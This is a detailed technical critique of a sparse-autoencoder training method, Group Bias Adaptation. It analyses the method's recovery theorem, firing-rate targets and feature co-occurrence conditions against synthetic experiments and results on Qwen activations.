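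Chen and colleagues also considered targets that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is about half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Targets of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on would take 100 groups to reach 0.1%. Dividing the 66,000 latents among them would leave only 660 per group, which Chen and colleagues warn could cause the autoencoder to miss features. They add that geometric spacing suits language, where a few features are common and a great many are rare.

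That last argument supports a wide range of targets but not groups of equal size. If most features are rare, the groups with low targets should arguably contain more latents. Chen and colleagues mention that groups could be unequal, but say they chose equal ones because these work well and are simpler to implement.

In the ICLR version, Chen and colleagues recommend a highest target of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lowest target between 0.001 and 0.0001, and at least ten groups. A highest target of 0.5 barely constrains the first group, because a latent with random weights and zero bias already fires on about half of all inputs. GBA has more settings than TopK, but they call it "nearly tuning-free" because their results on Qwen changed little within these ranges.

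### Why JumpReLU suits the method

GBA works by lowering biases. With ReLU, this also shrinks the activations that remain, and weak activations lose a larger proportion of their size. If a bias drops from 0 to −0.10, an activation of 0.50 falls to 0.40 and one of 0.15 falls to 0.05, so no single output scale can correct both. With JumpReLU, a lower bias changes only which tokens activate the latent.

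Chen and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU on activation vectors from layer 26 of Qwen, using text from GitHub. For TopK and L1, the choice made almost no difference to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction loss, but GBA did markedly better with JumpReLU. They attribute this to ReLU's smaller activations, which more latents have to fire to make up for, reducing sparsity. This would also explain why TopK and L1 were barely affected, since neither depends on low biases for its sparsity.

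GBA also avoids a difficulty in training JumpReLU. A very small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient for the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders, replaced it with an approximate gradient based on the tokens close to the threshold. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, describes their version as very difficult to train. It reports that training needed about 2 billion tokens and that L0 hardly fell during the first billion. GBA needs no gradient for the threshold because it sets the threshold by counting how often the latent fires. Chen and colleagues made eight passes through about 100 million tokens, but the two reports do not compare the methods on the same model.

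### What each method controls

TopK allows at most K latents to fire on each token, while GBA limits the number of tokens on which each latent fires. L1 sets neither limit. It penalises the size of the activations, so the number of latents that fire depends on how the penalty balances against the reconstruction loss.

| | L1 | TopK | GBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sets | Penalty strength λ | Number K | Target rates for the groups |
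| Active latents on one input | Varies | At most K | Varies |
| Firing rate of one latent | Not controlled | Not controlled | At most the target, unless the bias is at −1 |

The balance between the L1 penalty and the reconstruction loss can also shift during training, because the reconstruction loss changes as the weights improve. A fixed λ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed firing rate.

TopK fixes only the average firing rate across latents. With K = 300 and 66,000 latents, the average is 0.45%, but some latents could fire on a third of all tokens while others never fire. Under TopK, whether a latent fires on a token also depends on how strongly the other latents respond to that token. In GBA, a latent fires whenever its own pre-activation is positive, so a token that contains many features can activate many latents.

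The drawback of this flexibility is that the user can't choose L0 directly. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, so the targets give only an upper limit, and only if no latent exceeds its target. The ten default targets average 2.5%, which gives a limit of about 1,640 for 66,000 latents. The true L0 can be far lower, because latents may fire less often than their targets. Someone who needs 100 active latents per input can set K = 100 in TopK, but with GBA they would have to train the autoencoder, measure L0 and adjust the targets.

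## What does the recovery theorem prove, and about which algorithm?

The recovery theorem concerns a simpler procedure than GBA, in which every latent keeps the same negative bias throughout training. It proves that if the features are random directions and the bias is suitable, a wide enough autoencoder will have at least one latent along each feature after a few very large gradient steps. The required width is about a billion latents for 1,000 features, although simulations succeed with three or four latents per feature.

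### The procedure in the theorem

Chen and colleagues train only the weight vectors and hold everything else fixed.

| | In the theorem | GBA on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | One | Ten |
| Bias | Fixed at a negative value b | Starts at 0, then follows the firing counts |
| Output scale | Tends to 0 | Trained |
| Pre-bias | 0 | Trained |
| Activation function | A smooth version of ReLU | JumpReLU |
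| Each step | Gradient over all N tokens, then rescaling of each weight vector to length 1 | AdamW on a batch of 8,192 tokens |
| Number of steps | A small constant | About 98,000 |
| Feature directions | Independent Gaussian entries | Unknown |

The vanishing output scale matters most. The gradient for a latent's weight vector w contains the reconstruction error x − f(x), and f(x) is proportional to the output scale. As the scale tends to zero, the error becomes x itself, and the other latents drop out of the calculation. The gradient would vanish too, so Chen and colleagues divide it by the scale. This leaves

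g = Σ q(x) x, with q(x) = φ(w·x + b) + φ′(w·x + b)(w·x),

where the sum runs over all N tokens and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. If φ is close to ReLU, q(x) is nearly zero for a token that doesn't activate the latent and 2w·x + b for one that does. With a bias of −2.3, a token whose dot product with w is 3 gets a weight of 3.7, and a token whose dot product is 2 gets almost none.

Each step adds ηg to the weight vector w, where η is the learning rate, and rescales the result to length 1. The theorem requires η to be so large that ηg outweighs the old w, so each step in effect replaces w with a weighted average of the tokens on which the latent fired. The autoencoder's output stays close to zero throughout training, so the latents never jointly reconstruct the input.

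### The simplified theorem

The ICLR version first states the theorem for very regular data. Each token contains exactly s features, chosen at random, each with coefficient 1/√s, so each feature occurs in a fraction s/n of the tokens. The entries of V are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a weight vector of length 1, the dot products with the tokens follow the same distribution at the start of training, so the bias determines the firing rate p. A bias of −2.33 gives a rate of 1%.

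Let ε and ς be small constants between 0 and 1, and suppose that

M ≳ n · p^(−s/(1−ε)²),

1/n ≲ p ≲ min{ n^(−(1+1/s)/2), n^(−2(1+ε)²/s), d^(1−ς)/n },

η ≳ 1/(pN).

The signs ≳ and ≲ denote inequalities up to powers of log n. Then, with probability at least 1 − n^(−4ε), after at most 1/ς steps every feature has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it is 1 − o(1).

Some copies of the width condition omit the minus sign in the exponent. That can't be right, because p is less than 1 and the condition without the sign would allow fewer latents than features.

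Consider an example with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions and three features per token, ignoring ε and the powers of log n. The firing rate must be at least 0.1%. The first two upper limits are 1%, as is the third when ς = 0.5. At a firing rate of 1%, the theorem then gives recovery in two steps with 1,000 × 100³ (one billion) latents. A smaller ς raises the third limit but allows more steps.

Ignoring ε makes the result look better than it is, because the guaranteed probability of success tends to zero as ε does. With ε = 0.1, the probability for 1,000 features is at least 94%, but the highest allowed firing rate falls to about 0.4% and the required width rises to nearly a trillion.

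The probability is also over the random draw of the features and the starting weights. A language model has one fixed set of features, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that set is recoverable.

### The full theorem

The full theorem is Theorem 6.1 in the June 2025 version and Theorem B.2 in the ICLR version. It still assumes Gaussian features but allows any coefficient matrix that meets the decomposable-data conditions, including low co-occurrence. It uses two new quantities to describe the coefficients.

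The signal strength hᵢ measures how large feature i's coefficient gets. It is the largest h for which the coefficient is at least h in at least a 1/polylog(n) fraction of the tokens containing the feature, where polylog(n) is some fixed power of log n. A feature can therefore be weak in most of its tokens and still have a high signal strength.

The concentration coefficient h⋆ describes all the features together. Roughly, if every nonzero coefficient were replaced by h⋆, the proof's estimates of interference would be at least as high as they are for the real coefficients. Chen and colleagues' suggestion to think of h⋆ as the variance of the nonzero coefficients is misleading, because equal coefficients have zero variance but an h⋆ of 1/√s.

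With ρ₁ for the frequency of the most common feature, the conditions are:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Width | log M / log n ≳ 1 + b² / (2(1−ε)² hᵢ² log n) for every feature i |
| Bias range | 1 ≳ b² / (2 log n) ≳ max{ ½ + ½h⋆², 2(1+ε)²h⋆², 1 − (1−ς) log d / log n } |
| Feature balance | Nᵢ/N ≥ ρ₁ / polylog(n) and hᵢ² ≫ log log n / log n for every feature i |
| Learning rate | log η ≳ b²/2 − log N |

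Here ≳ ignores terms of order log log n / log n. The number of steps, the success probability and the conclusion are the same as before. The simplified theorem follows from setting hᵢ and h⋆ to 1/√s and replacing exp(b²/2) with 1/p, which is accurate up to powers of log n.

The weakest feature determines the width, because the condition must hold for every i. A more general version in the appendix gives conditions for each feature separately, so a narrower autoencoder still has a guarantee for the stronger features.

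The second half of the balance condition is quite restrictive. With equal coefficients, hᵢ² is 1/s, so s must be far below log n / log log n. For a million features, that ratio is only about 5.3. Any fixed s meets the condition once n is large enough, but at practical sizes s can't be much larger than 3.

### Why s must be at least 3

No firing rate satisfies the conditions when s, the number of features in a token, is 1 or 2. The lower limit on the firing rate is 1/n, but the second upper limit is below 1/n² for s = 1 and just below 1/n for s = 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem needs s ≥ 3.

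This is strange, because s = 1 should be the easiest case. Each token is then a copy of a single feature, so collecting the distinct tokens would give a list of the features.

The theorem excludes data whose tokens contain only one or two features because of a precaution in its proof. The proof requires a bias low enough that, at the start, no single unwanted feature can activate a latent by chance, even with the worst overlap among roughly n² pairs of latents and features. When a token contains so few features, each coefficient is large, so a chance overlap adds more to the dot product. The bias would then have to be so low that the latent fired on less than 1/n of the tokens. The exclusion gives no reason to expect the procedure itself to fail on such data.

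In the full theorem, the same precaution requires h⋆ to be below 1/√2 (about 0.71). This also excludes data in which most coefficients exceed this bound, even if some tokens contain many features.

### How many latents the theorem requires

Chen and colleagues describe the required width as growing linearly with the number of features when p is fixed. But p can't stay fixed as n grows, because its upper limit falls. With s = 3, the highest allowed rate is about n^(−2/3), and the width is

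n · (n^(2/3))³ = n³.

For larger s, the highest firing rate p is n^(−(1+1/s)/2), provided that d is large enough, and the width at that rate is of order n^((s+3)/2). With ten features per token, the exponent is 6.5, so 1,000 features would need more than 10¹⁹ latents. Lower firing rates require even more latents, and at p = 1/n the exponent rises to s + 1.

Chen and colleagues train autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on Qwen. The cube root of 66,000 is about 40, so even with s = 3 the theorem would cover only around 40 features in a 1,536-dimensional space.

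The theorem requires far fewer latents for features with larger coefficients. If each token contains ten features with equal coefficients, each coefficient is 0.32. At a firing rate of 1%, the theorem then requires 10²⁰ latents per feature. If a feature instead reaches a coefficient of 0.6 in a non-negligible share of its tokens, the number falls to about 360,000. However, large coefficients tend to raise h⋆, which narrows the range of allowed biases.

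### The width experiments

Chen and colleagues used ten million synthetic tokens, with 384 features in 100 dimensions, to test the effect of width. They varied the number of latents and the number of features per token, and used equal coefficients and a target firing rate of 1%. Their setup differed from the theorem's in that the output scale was 1, so the latents interacted, and they trained with AdamW on small batches and used an ordinary ReLU.

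The autoencoders recovered the features with at most three latents per feature, or 1,152 in total. For s = 3 and this firing rate, the theorem requires 384 million latents, over 300,000 times as many. In another test, GBA recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions with 16,384 latents, far fewer than n³, which is about 69 billion. TopK did equally well in that test, so the result doesn't depend on controlling firing rates.

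Chen and colleagues' explanation is that interacting latents avoid duplicates. Suppose one latent has learned v₁ and reconstructs it well. When a token contains v₁, v₂ and v₃, the reconstruction error x − f(x) contains only v₂ and v₃. The gradient for every other latent is built from this error, so it no longer pulls them towards v₁, and they can learn other features. In the theorem, f(x) is zero, and nothing keeps a thousand latents from learning the same feature. The only way to ensure that every feature is learned is to start with an enormous number of random latents.

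This explanation of why a smaller autoencoder can succeed is plausible and follows directly from the gradient, but no theorem covers that case.

The experiments confirm that denser data need more latents, but the required width grows far more slowly than in the theorem. Chen and colleagues also say that the experiments match the predicted exponential growth of M with s, because the boundary of the successful region is roughly a straight line when M is on a logarithmic scale. But at a firing rate of 1%, the theorem multiplies the width by 100 for each additional feature per token. In the experiments, full recovery needs at least 384 latents and the largest autoencoder had 1,152, so the successful widths differ by at most a factor of three.

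### How well the other simplifications hold up

Chen and colleagues argue that fixing the bias loses no generality. In their model, the dot products follow nearly the same bell curve for a constant number of steps, so a fixed bias keeps the firing rate near p, and an adaptation rule would barely change the bias. This is a good argument within the model, but the theorem still doesn't cover bias adaptation, the idea that gives the procedure its name. The theorem assumes random weights and biases already at their final values, whereas in GBA the biases start at zero and the firing rates fall from about 50% while the weights are already changing.

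The restriction to one group is less serious. Because the latents don't interact, the same analysis applies to each group separately, and a feature needs only one group with a suitable bias. But that group must meet the width condition on its own, so with ten equal groups the whole autoencoder would have to be ten times as wide.

The theorem assumes a smooth activation function. Chen and colleagues say that a more careful analysis could probably handle ReLU, but leave it to future work. They give softplus, log(1 + eˣ), as an example of a suitable function, but ordinary softplus doesn't meet their definition, which requires the function to be almost zero just below the threshold. At −0.3, softplus is still 0.55. They also give a sharpened version that meets the definition and is very close to ReLU, so the gap between the theorem and ReLU seems small. The gap to JumpReLU is larger, because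 JumpReLU jumps at its threshold and so violates the smoothness condition however closely one approximates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and defend JumpReLU on its empirical results.

The proof sets the pre-bias to zero on the grounds that the data are centred. This is nearly true in the simplified model. The coefficients are never negative, so the average token isn't exactly zero, but its length is only about √(s/n) of a typical token's, or about 5% with 1,000 features and three per token. Rescaling the weights to length 1 is also reasonable if only directions matter. But these two choices remove the feedback loop between pre-bias, weight length and bias that made the limit of −1 necessary in practice, so the theorem can't explain that instability or show that the limit fixes it.

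The Gaussian assumption is harder to defend. The proof uses it to bound the overlap between features and to show that the dot products keep their bell-shaped distribution as the weights change. For the second, it separates what earlier steps have revealed about the features from what is still independent noise. Chen and colleagues say that extending this technique to other distributions is not trivial.

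The paper cites synthetic experiments with features distributed uniformly on a sphere as evidence that the Gaussian assumption isn't essential. This is a very weak test, because dividing a Gaussian vector by its length gives exactly a uniform point on the sphere. The feature directions therefore have the same distribution under both assumptions. Only the lengths differ, and in 100 dimensions the length of a Gaussian vector varies by only about 7%. A more informative test would use features whose directions are related, such as "blue circle" and "blue square".

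Their other evidence is that GBA works well on activation vectors from language models, whose features are presumably not Gaussian. But those results don't measure recovery, so they don't show that the theorem's conclusion holds. The June version suggests that incoherence alone might be enough for the analysis of training, as it is for the uniqueness theorem, but this remains a conjecture.

### One good latent per feature

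The theorem's conclusion covers n of the M latents. With 1,000 features and a billion latents, that is one latent in a million. The definition of recovery allows the rest to be anything.

The theorem also gives no way to find the latents that recover features. The proof picks a latent for each feature by its overlap with that feature at the start of training, which requires knowing the feature.

A latent with the right direction can still fire on tokens that don't contain its feature. In the example with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, suppose a latent points exactly along v₁ and has the bias for a 1% firing rate. It fires on nearly all of the 0.3% of tokens that contain v₁. Its dot products with the other tokens follow the bell curve, so it also fires on about 1% of those. Roughly three quarters of its activations are therefore on tokens without v₁. These activations are typically about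 a tenth as strong as the correct ones, so a higher threshold would remove most of them. The theorem doesn't include that step because it concerns only directions.

### Earlier proofs

Chen and colleagues describe their theorem as, to their knowledge, the first to prove that a training algorithm for sparse autoencoders recovers all the features. This is true only in a narrow sense, and the ICLR version cites none of the three closest predecessors. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved recovery for an algorithm that a simple neural network could run, and supplied a separate procedure for finding a good starting point. They needed only a polynomial number of data points and an incoherent dictionary, with no Gaussian assumption, but their algorithm was not ordinary autoencoder training. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017),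 in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, showed that the expected gradient of a ReLU autoencoder almost vanishes near the true dictionary, but did not prove that training reaches it. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved that gradient descent on the reconstruction loss brings a tied-weight autoencoder close to the true dictionary, including for nonnegative sparse coefficients and ReLU with a bias that shrinks towards zero. However, their proof assumes unlimited data, at most a constant multiple of d features, and starting weights already close to the true features. The last assumption mattered in their small simulation, where training from random weights reduced the loss but did not recover the dictionary. The new theorem allows random starting weights and a number of features that grows as any fixed power of d, but it requires Gaussian features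 and an enormous width.

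## How does a feature's frequency affect whether it is recovered?

The theorem allows a range of biases, which corresponds to a range of firing rates because a lower bias makes a latent fire on fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues turn this range into a rule they call "neuron resonance": a latent can learn a feature if it fires about as often as the feature occurs, or somewhat more often. Their experiments broadly support the rule when all features are equally common. In language, some features are far more common than others, and no theorem covers this case. The main evidence for this case is a small experiment in which GBA performed better than BA.

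### The band of firing rates

A latent that has already learned a feature fires about as often as the feature occurs, so a match after training proves little. The claim is that if training keeps a random latent at a suitable firing rate, the latent can go on to learn a feature. For a feature with frequency f, the suitable rates are

f ≲ p ≲ min{√f, d·f},

up to logarithmic factors. The band starts at f and extends upwards, so the two frequencies don't have to match closely. If a feature occurs in one token per million, √f is one in a thousand. With at least 1,000 dimensions, a latent could start out firing a thousand times as often as the feature occurs and still be in the band.

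The limit d·f comes from a competition between tokens. Most of the tokens that a training step averages don't contain the feature, and they tend to keep the weight vector where it was. The tokens that do contain it are fewer, but each has a stronger effect, because a token's dot product with the direction of a feature it contains grows like √d. Let α be the latent's cosine similarity with the feature before a step and α′ the similarity after it. Without noise and logarithmic factors, the proof gives

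1/α′ ≤ 1 + (p / (d·f)) · (1/α).

With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions and three features per token, f is 0.3% and d·f is 30%. At a firing rate of 1%, a latent that starts with a similarity of 0.2 reaches at least 0.86 after one step and 0.96 after two. At a firing rate of 50%, the lower bound after one step is 0.11, which is below the starting similarity, so the proof no longer guarantees progress.

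The √f limit comes from interference. Tokens that lack the feature still share other features, so their contributions to the average don't fully cancel, and the remainder grows with the firing rate. When tokens contain many features, the proof requires p to be below 1/√n, which is roughly √f only because every feature in the theorem has a frequency near 1/n.

The lower limit has a similar cause. If a latent fires less often than some common feature appears, a chance overlap with that feature can largely determine when the latent fires.

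The logarithmic factors are large. The proof requires p to be well above s·ρ₁·(log n)³, where ρ₁ is the frequency of the most common feature. With 65,536 equally common features and three per token, this lower limit is about 19%, hundreds of times the upper limit, so no firing rate strictly satisfies both. The formula therefore describes how the band changes with n and d, but its numerical limits are only a rough guide.

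### Where the upper limit levels off

The formula with √f assumes that s is large, but Chen and colleagues use s = 3 in the experiments that they compare with it. For s = 3, the theorem's limits are

1/n ≲ p ≲ min{n^(−2/3), d/n},

if we ignore its two small constants. With n = 65,536, this gives:

| Dimensions d | Lower limit | Upper limit, s = 3 | Upper limit, large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
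| 40 | 0.000015 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.000015 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| 256 or more | 0.000015 | 0.0006 | 0.0039 |

The true frequency, 3/65,536 or about 0.000046, is inside the band in every row.

For s = 3, the upper limit stops rising where d/n equals n^(−2/3), which is at d = n^(1/3), or about 40 dimensions. Chen and colleagues instead put the change at √n, which is 256 here, and call the cases on either side of it heavy and light superposition. The general formula for the change is n^((1−1/s)/2), which approaches √n only as s grows. With ten features per token (s = 10), the change would come at about 147 dimensions. But another of the theorem's conditions keeps s close to 3 at practical sizes, so the change at √n is a limiting case. Chen and colleagues are clearer about this in the June 2025 version of the paper, where they say that √n is the transition in the extreme case where h⋆,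 their measure of coefficient size, is very small.

Chen and colleagues expect a narrow band in language models because these models store many more features than they have dimensions. But by their formula, the limit d·f applies only if the number of features, n, exceeds d², not just the number of dimensions, d. For the 1,536-dimensional activation vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, that means more than 2.4 million features. With s = 3, n would have to exceed d³, or 3.6 billion. Nobody knows how many features Qwen has, so we can't tell whether its band is narrow in this sense.

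### What the heatmaps show

Chen and colleagues tested the band by training autoencoders with BA at many combinations of target firing rate and dimension, and plotted the feature recovery rates in two heatmaps. All features were equally common, and each token contained three features. The first heatmap shows results for 128 features and 512 latents, and the second for 65,536 features and about 262,000 latents.

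The results broadly agree with the theory. With 128 features, recovery was high over a wide range of rates above f, especially when there were more dimensions than features. With 65,536 features in fewer than 256 dimensions, the region of successful recovery was a diagonal band that narrowed as the number of dimensions fell, as the limit d·f predicts.

With 128 features, the theorem's band for s = 3 runs from 0.8% to 3.9%, and the features fall within it, occurring in 2.3% of tokens. But in the June version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders also learned features outside the predicted region when d was above √n. They suggest that this may be because the algorithm in the experiment differs slightly from the one in the theorem, and because the theorem gives sufficient conditions for recovery but doesn't show that recovery fails elsewhere. In the ICLR version, they omit this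 discussion and say that the theory "perfectly matches" the findings.

The large heatmap is also weaker evidence than it looks for the theorem at s = 3. The theorem predicts the diagonal edge only up to about 40 dimensions, after which the limit should be flat. If the measured edge keeps rising up to 256 dimensions, it supports the large-s formula even though s is small.

The band may also be wide because BA's target only caps how often a latent fires. A target above the feature's frequency therefore does little harm, while one below it does more because the latent must miss some of the feature's occurrences. This difference would produce a band that starts near f and extends upwards even if the theorem's account of the upper limit were wrong. To separate the two explanations, we would need the latents' actual firing rates during training.

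### The balance condition

All these calculations assume that features are equally frequent. The full theorem relaxes this slightly with its feature-balance condition, which requires every feature's frequency to be at least ρ₁/polylog(n). Each token has at most s features, so the features' frequencies add up to at most s and average at most s/n. The balance condition also prevents any frequency from being far from the others, so they all stay close to 1/n.

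The condition doesn't set a definite limit on how much more common one feature can be than another, because polylog(n) can be any fixed power of log n. With 65,536 features, log n is about 11, so the most common feature can be up to about 11 times as common as the rarest if the power is 1, and up to about 123 times as common if the power is 2.

The proof needs balance because common features can contaminate a latent that is learning a rare one. It bounds how far the weight vector moves in directions other than its starting direction and the target feature. Relative to the latent's progress towards the target, this bound can grow by a factor of about ρ₁/f at each step. If the target is nearly as common as the most common feature, the factor is modest, and the latent reaches the target before the bound becomes too loose to be useful. If the target is a thousand times rarer, the bound becomes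 useless almost immediately.

If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and polylog(n) is (log n)², only the 123 most common of the 65,536 features meet the condition. This number grows far more slowly than n, so the share of features the theorem covers would approach zero as n increases. Such data would also break the theorem's limit on co-occurrence, because a very common feature appears alongside many others.

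### Adding groups does not remove the condition

Chen and colleagues extend their analysis to GBA by applying it to each group separately. They write that GBA learns a feature of frequency f if one group's firing rate meets the bias condition.

This is correct only if the feature also meets the other conditions, including balance. In the most general form of the theorem, in Appendix G of the ICLR version, a few very rare features don't invalidate the guarantee for the rest. But each feature the guarantee covers must occur in at least a share ρ₁/polylog(n) of the tokens. Adding groups of latents doesn't change ρ₁, because it is a property of the data.

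Contrary to what the resonance rule suggests, the bias condition also gives no reason to assign rare features to latents that fire rarely, because it depends on n, d and the sizes of the coefficients but not on the frequency of the individual feature.

The proof does not cover the groups that GBA uses for rare features, because its lower limit on the firing rate depends on ρ₁. If some feature occurs in 10% of tokens, every group has to fire on more than 10% of tokens, even before we include the logarithmic factors, so a group with a target of 0.1% is outside the proof. Such a group may still work in practice, but the theorem does not support GBA's main idea, which is to use different firing rates for features of very different frequencies.

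### Common and rare features in the same data

The best evidence for that idea is an experiment with 384 features in 100 dimensions, three features per token and 1,024 latents. Chen and colleagues made half the features more common than the rest and varied the ratio between the two frequencies while keeping the average fixed. They compared BA with a target of 1% to GBA with four groups.

Both methods recovered the rare features less reliably than the common ones. BA's recovery rate dropped sharply once the rare features were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. GBA still learned a considerable portion of the rare features when that ratio was below 0.1.

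The balance condition suggests that BA failed because the common features interfere with learning the rare ones. In the proof, a lower firing rate reduces this interference, so GBA's groups with lower targets may help. Interaction between latents may also help, since it discourages them from all learning the same common features. The resonance formula doesn't explain BA's failure. At a ratio of 0.1, the common features occur in about 1.4% of tokens and the rare ones in about 0.14%. The square root of 0.14% is 3.8%, so BA's target of 1% is well inside the band for the rare features.

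Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the two halves differed in coefficient size instead of frequency. Features with larger coefficients were easier to learn, but GBA had no clear advantage over BA. This supports the view that grouping helps with differences in frequency specifically, not with weak features in general.

A tenfold difference in frequency is small compared with the range GBA is meant to handle, since its recommended targets span at least 500 to 1. The synthetic data also never contain more than two frequencies at once. Varied frequencies cause problems for other methods too. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their 3,200 synthetic features different frequencies, every design they tested captured only the most frequent ones, though TopK again did best.

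Remedies for dead latents can also improve the recovery of rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, divided into fifths by frequency. Two standard remedies, resetting dead latents and adding an extra loss that gives them a gradient, both improved recovery, even among rare features. The paper's own method, BeFOND, had higher recovery than either in every fifth. These results suggest that rare features are hard to learn partly because latents die before learning them. But the breakdown by frequency comes from a single training run per method, and the methods had different target sparsities.

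### Tokens with different numbers of features

Chen and colleagues added another test in the ICLR version to show the advantage of controlling firing rates over fixing the number of active latents. They generated 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the tokens contained three features each and the other half contained 20 each, but every feature appeared equally often, in about 9% of tokens. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents.

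| Share of features recovered | TopK, K = 20 | TopK, K = 30 | TopK, K = 50 | GBA, targets from 50% to 0.1% | GBA, targets from 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At cosine 0.8 | 100% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 100% | 38.3% |
| At cosine 0.9 | 98.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 100% | 3.9% |

With a good setting, the two methods are almost equal. At the stricter threshold, 98.4% and 100% differ by two features out of 128. With larger values of K, TopK's latents still point roughly towards the features, but most no longer pass the 0.9 threshold.

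TopK may be less fragile than this experiment suggests, because the values of K were all well above the average number of features per token. Chen and colleagues describe 20, 30 and 50 as reasonable guesses for that average, but it is 11.5, and they tested no K below 20. The experiment therefore shows that TopK is sensitive to a K that is too high, but not how it would perform with a K near the average.

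GBA did far worse than TopK when its own setting was wrong. In the last column, its highest target is 1%, about a ninth of the features' true frequency, and only five of the 128 features passed at 0.9. A latent that meets this target can fire on at most about a ninth of the tokens that contain its feature. These are probably tokens in which other features increase the dot product, so training pulls the weight vector towards a mixture of features. GBA's lower limit on the bias is meant to protect features more common than the highest target, but it didn't prevent this failure.

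This is the clearest evidence that firing rates matter, since the two versions of GBA differ only in their targets. The result does not confirm the theorem, although Chen and colleagues say their analysis predicts the perfect score. Each token contains 20 of only 128 features, so the data are much too dense for the theorem to apply. Even the theorem's highest upper limit on the firing rate, 1/√n, is 8.8%, slightly below the frequency of the features.

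The 3.9% also qualifies the claim that GBA is "nearly tuning-free", but it doesn't refute the recommended settings. A user who follows them doesn't need to know the true frequency, because the highest target, 50%, is above the frequency of almost any feature one would want to find. With ten groups, the full range includes targets of about 13% and 25%, both inside the resonance band for a frequency of 9%. Each group has about 819 latents, more than six for every feature, so the groups with unsuitable targets do no harm.

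But the settings matter a great deal outside that recommendation. The experiment doesn't show where the failure begins, because it tested only two highest targets, 50% and 1%. The June version's default of 10% would have been only just above the true frequency. GBA users no longer have to get a single number about right, but they still have to choose a wide enough range of targets.

A wide range of targets is easy to choose if the only goal is recovery and there are spare latents. It is harder if the user also wants a particular L0, which the recommended settings don't determine. Chen and colleagues had to adjust the lowest target, the group sizes and the step size for reviving silent latents to reach different values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B.

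## What happens when features occur together?

The recovery theorem assumes that features rarely occur on the same token. This condition, ρ₂ ≪ 1/√n, holds easily when features occur independently. But a single very common feature violates it, as does any pair in which one feature implies the other, and language has many of both. Autoencoders can still learn features that are merely correlated if they have enough latents and enough of them can fire at once. Features that imply one another are harder to recover because the sparsest dictionary is then often not the true one.

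### Which data meet the condition

Chen and colleagues define ρ₂ as the largest share, over all pairs of features, of one feature's tokens that also contain the other. If each token contains s of the n features, chosen at random, then a token with one given feature also contains s − 1 of the other n − 1. The share is therefore about (s − 1)/(n − 1) for every pair, which falls much faster than 1/√n as n grows.

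Now suppose that only a few tokens with the feature "code" also contain "Python", but every "Python" token contains "code". That makes ρ₂ equal to 1, its highest possible value, so the condition fails for any n.

Even unrelated features can cause a problem. If a feature occurs in 10% of tokens, independently of everything else, it also occurs in 10% of the tokens that contain "Python", so ρ₂ is at least 0.1.

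| Data | ρ₂ | 256 features (threshold 0.0625) | One million features (threshold 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random features per token | 2/(n − 1) | 0.008, below | 0.000002, below |
| One independent feature in 1% of tokens | At least 0.01 | Below | Above |
| One independent feature in 10% of tokens | At least 0.1 | Above | Above |
| "Python" implies "code" | 1 | Above | Above |

So all frequencies must be far below 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million features. GBA's highest targets, 10% and later 50%, are far above that. A feature that occurs in 10% of tokens meets the condition only if there are far fewer than 100 features in total, and one that occurs in 50% only if there are far fewer than four. The targets don't prove that such common features exist, but several latents on Qwen did fire on more than 10% of tokens.

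This is unavoidable for a common feature, whichever other features it occurs with. If every token contains exactly three features, a feature that appears in 10% of tokens must appear in at least 6.9% of some other feature's tokens, because each token that contains it also contains two others.

The condition also requires more data than the stated minimum of one token per feature. If a feature occurs with another in any token, the share is at least 1 divided by the number of tokens that contain the feature. Each feature must therefore occur in far more than √n tokens. With a million features and three per token, that requires far more than 333 million tokens, but the training data for Qwen had about 100 million.

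### The uniqueness proof needs less

The threshold of 1/√n is stricter than necessary for the uniqueness theorem. The proof averages the tokens that contain a given feature and bounds the sum of the other features' squared contributions by nρ₂², as if every other feature appeared in as many of those tokens as the most frequent one does. They can't all appear that often if each token contains at most s features, because the fractions of those tokens that contain each other feature then add up to at most s − 1, and the sum of their squares is at most (s − 1)ρ₂.

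With a million features, three active per token and a ρ₂ of 5%, the first bound is 2,500, which is too large to be useful, and the second is 0.1. For a fixed s, the argument works whenever ρ₂ tends to zero, however slowly. This alone doesn't loosen the training theorem, because its proof also uses the condition. It also doesn't help with hierarchies, where ρ₂ stays at 1.

### The synthetic test

Chen and colleagues describe 1/√n as the critical threshold for their algorithm too. They tested this with 256 Gaussian features in 48 dimensions and three features per token. They trained 2,048 latents by BA with a target of 1%, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.946. The recovery rate dropped sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√256 = 0.0625. Below the threshold, a distinct group of latents matched features closely, but this group had disappeared at the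 threshold.

This is good evidence that co-occurrence harms recovery, but a test with one value of n can't show that the limit falls as 1/√n. The ratio s/d, for instance, is also 0.0625 here, so the limit could depend on that instead. Another of their experiments suggests that the limit isn't general. Chen and colleagues report that GBA recovered every feature in the data with 128 features, where half the tokens contain three features and half contain 20. If the features in each token are random, ρ₂ is about 0.13 in that data, which is above the limit of 1/√128, or 0.088.

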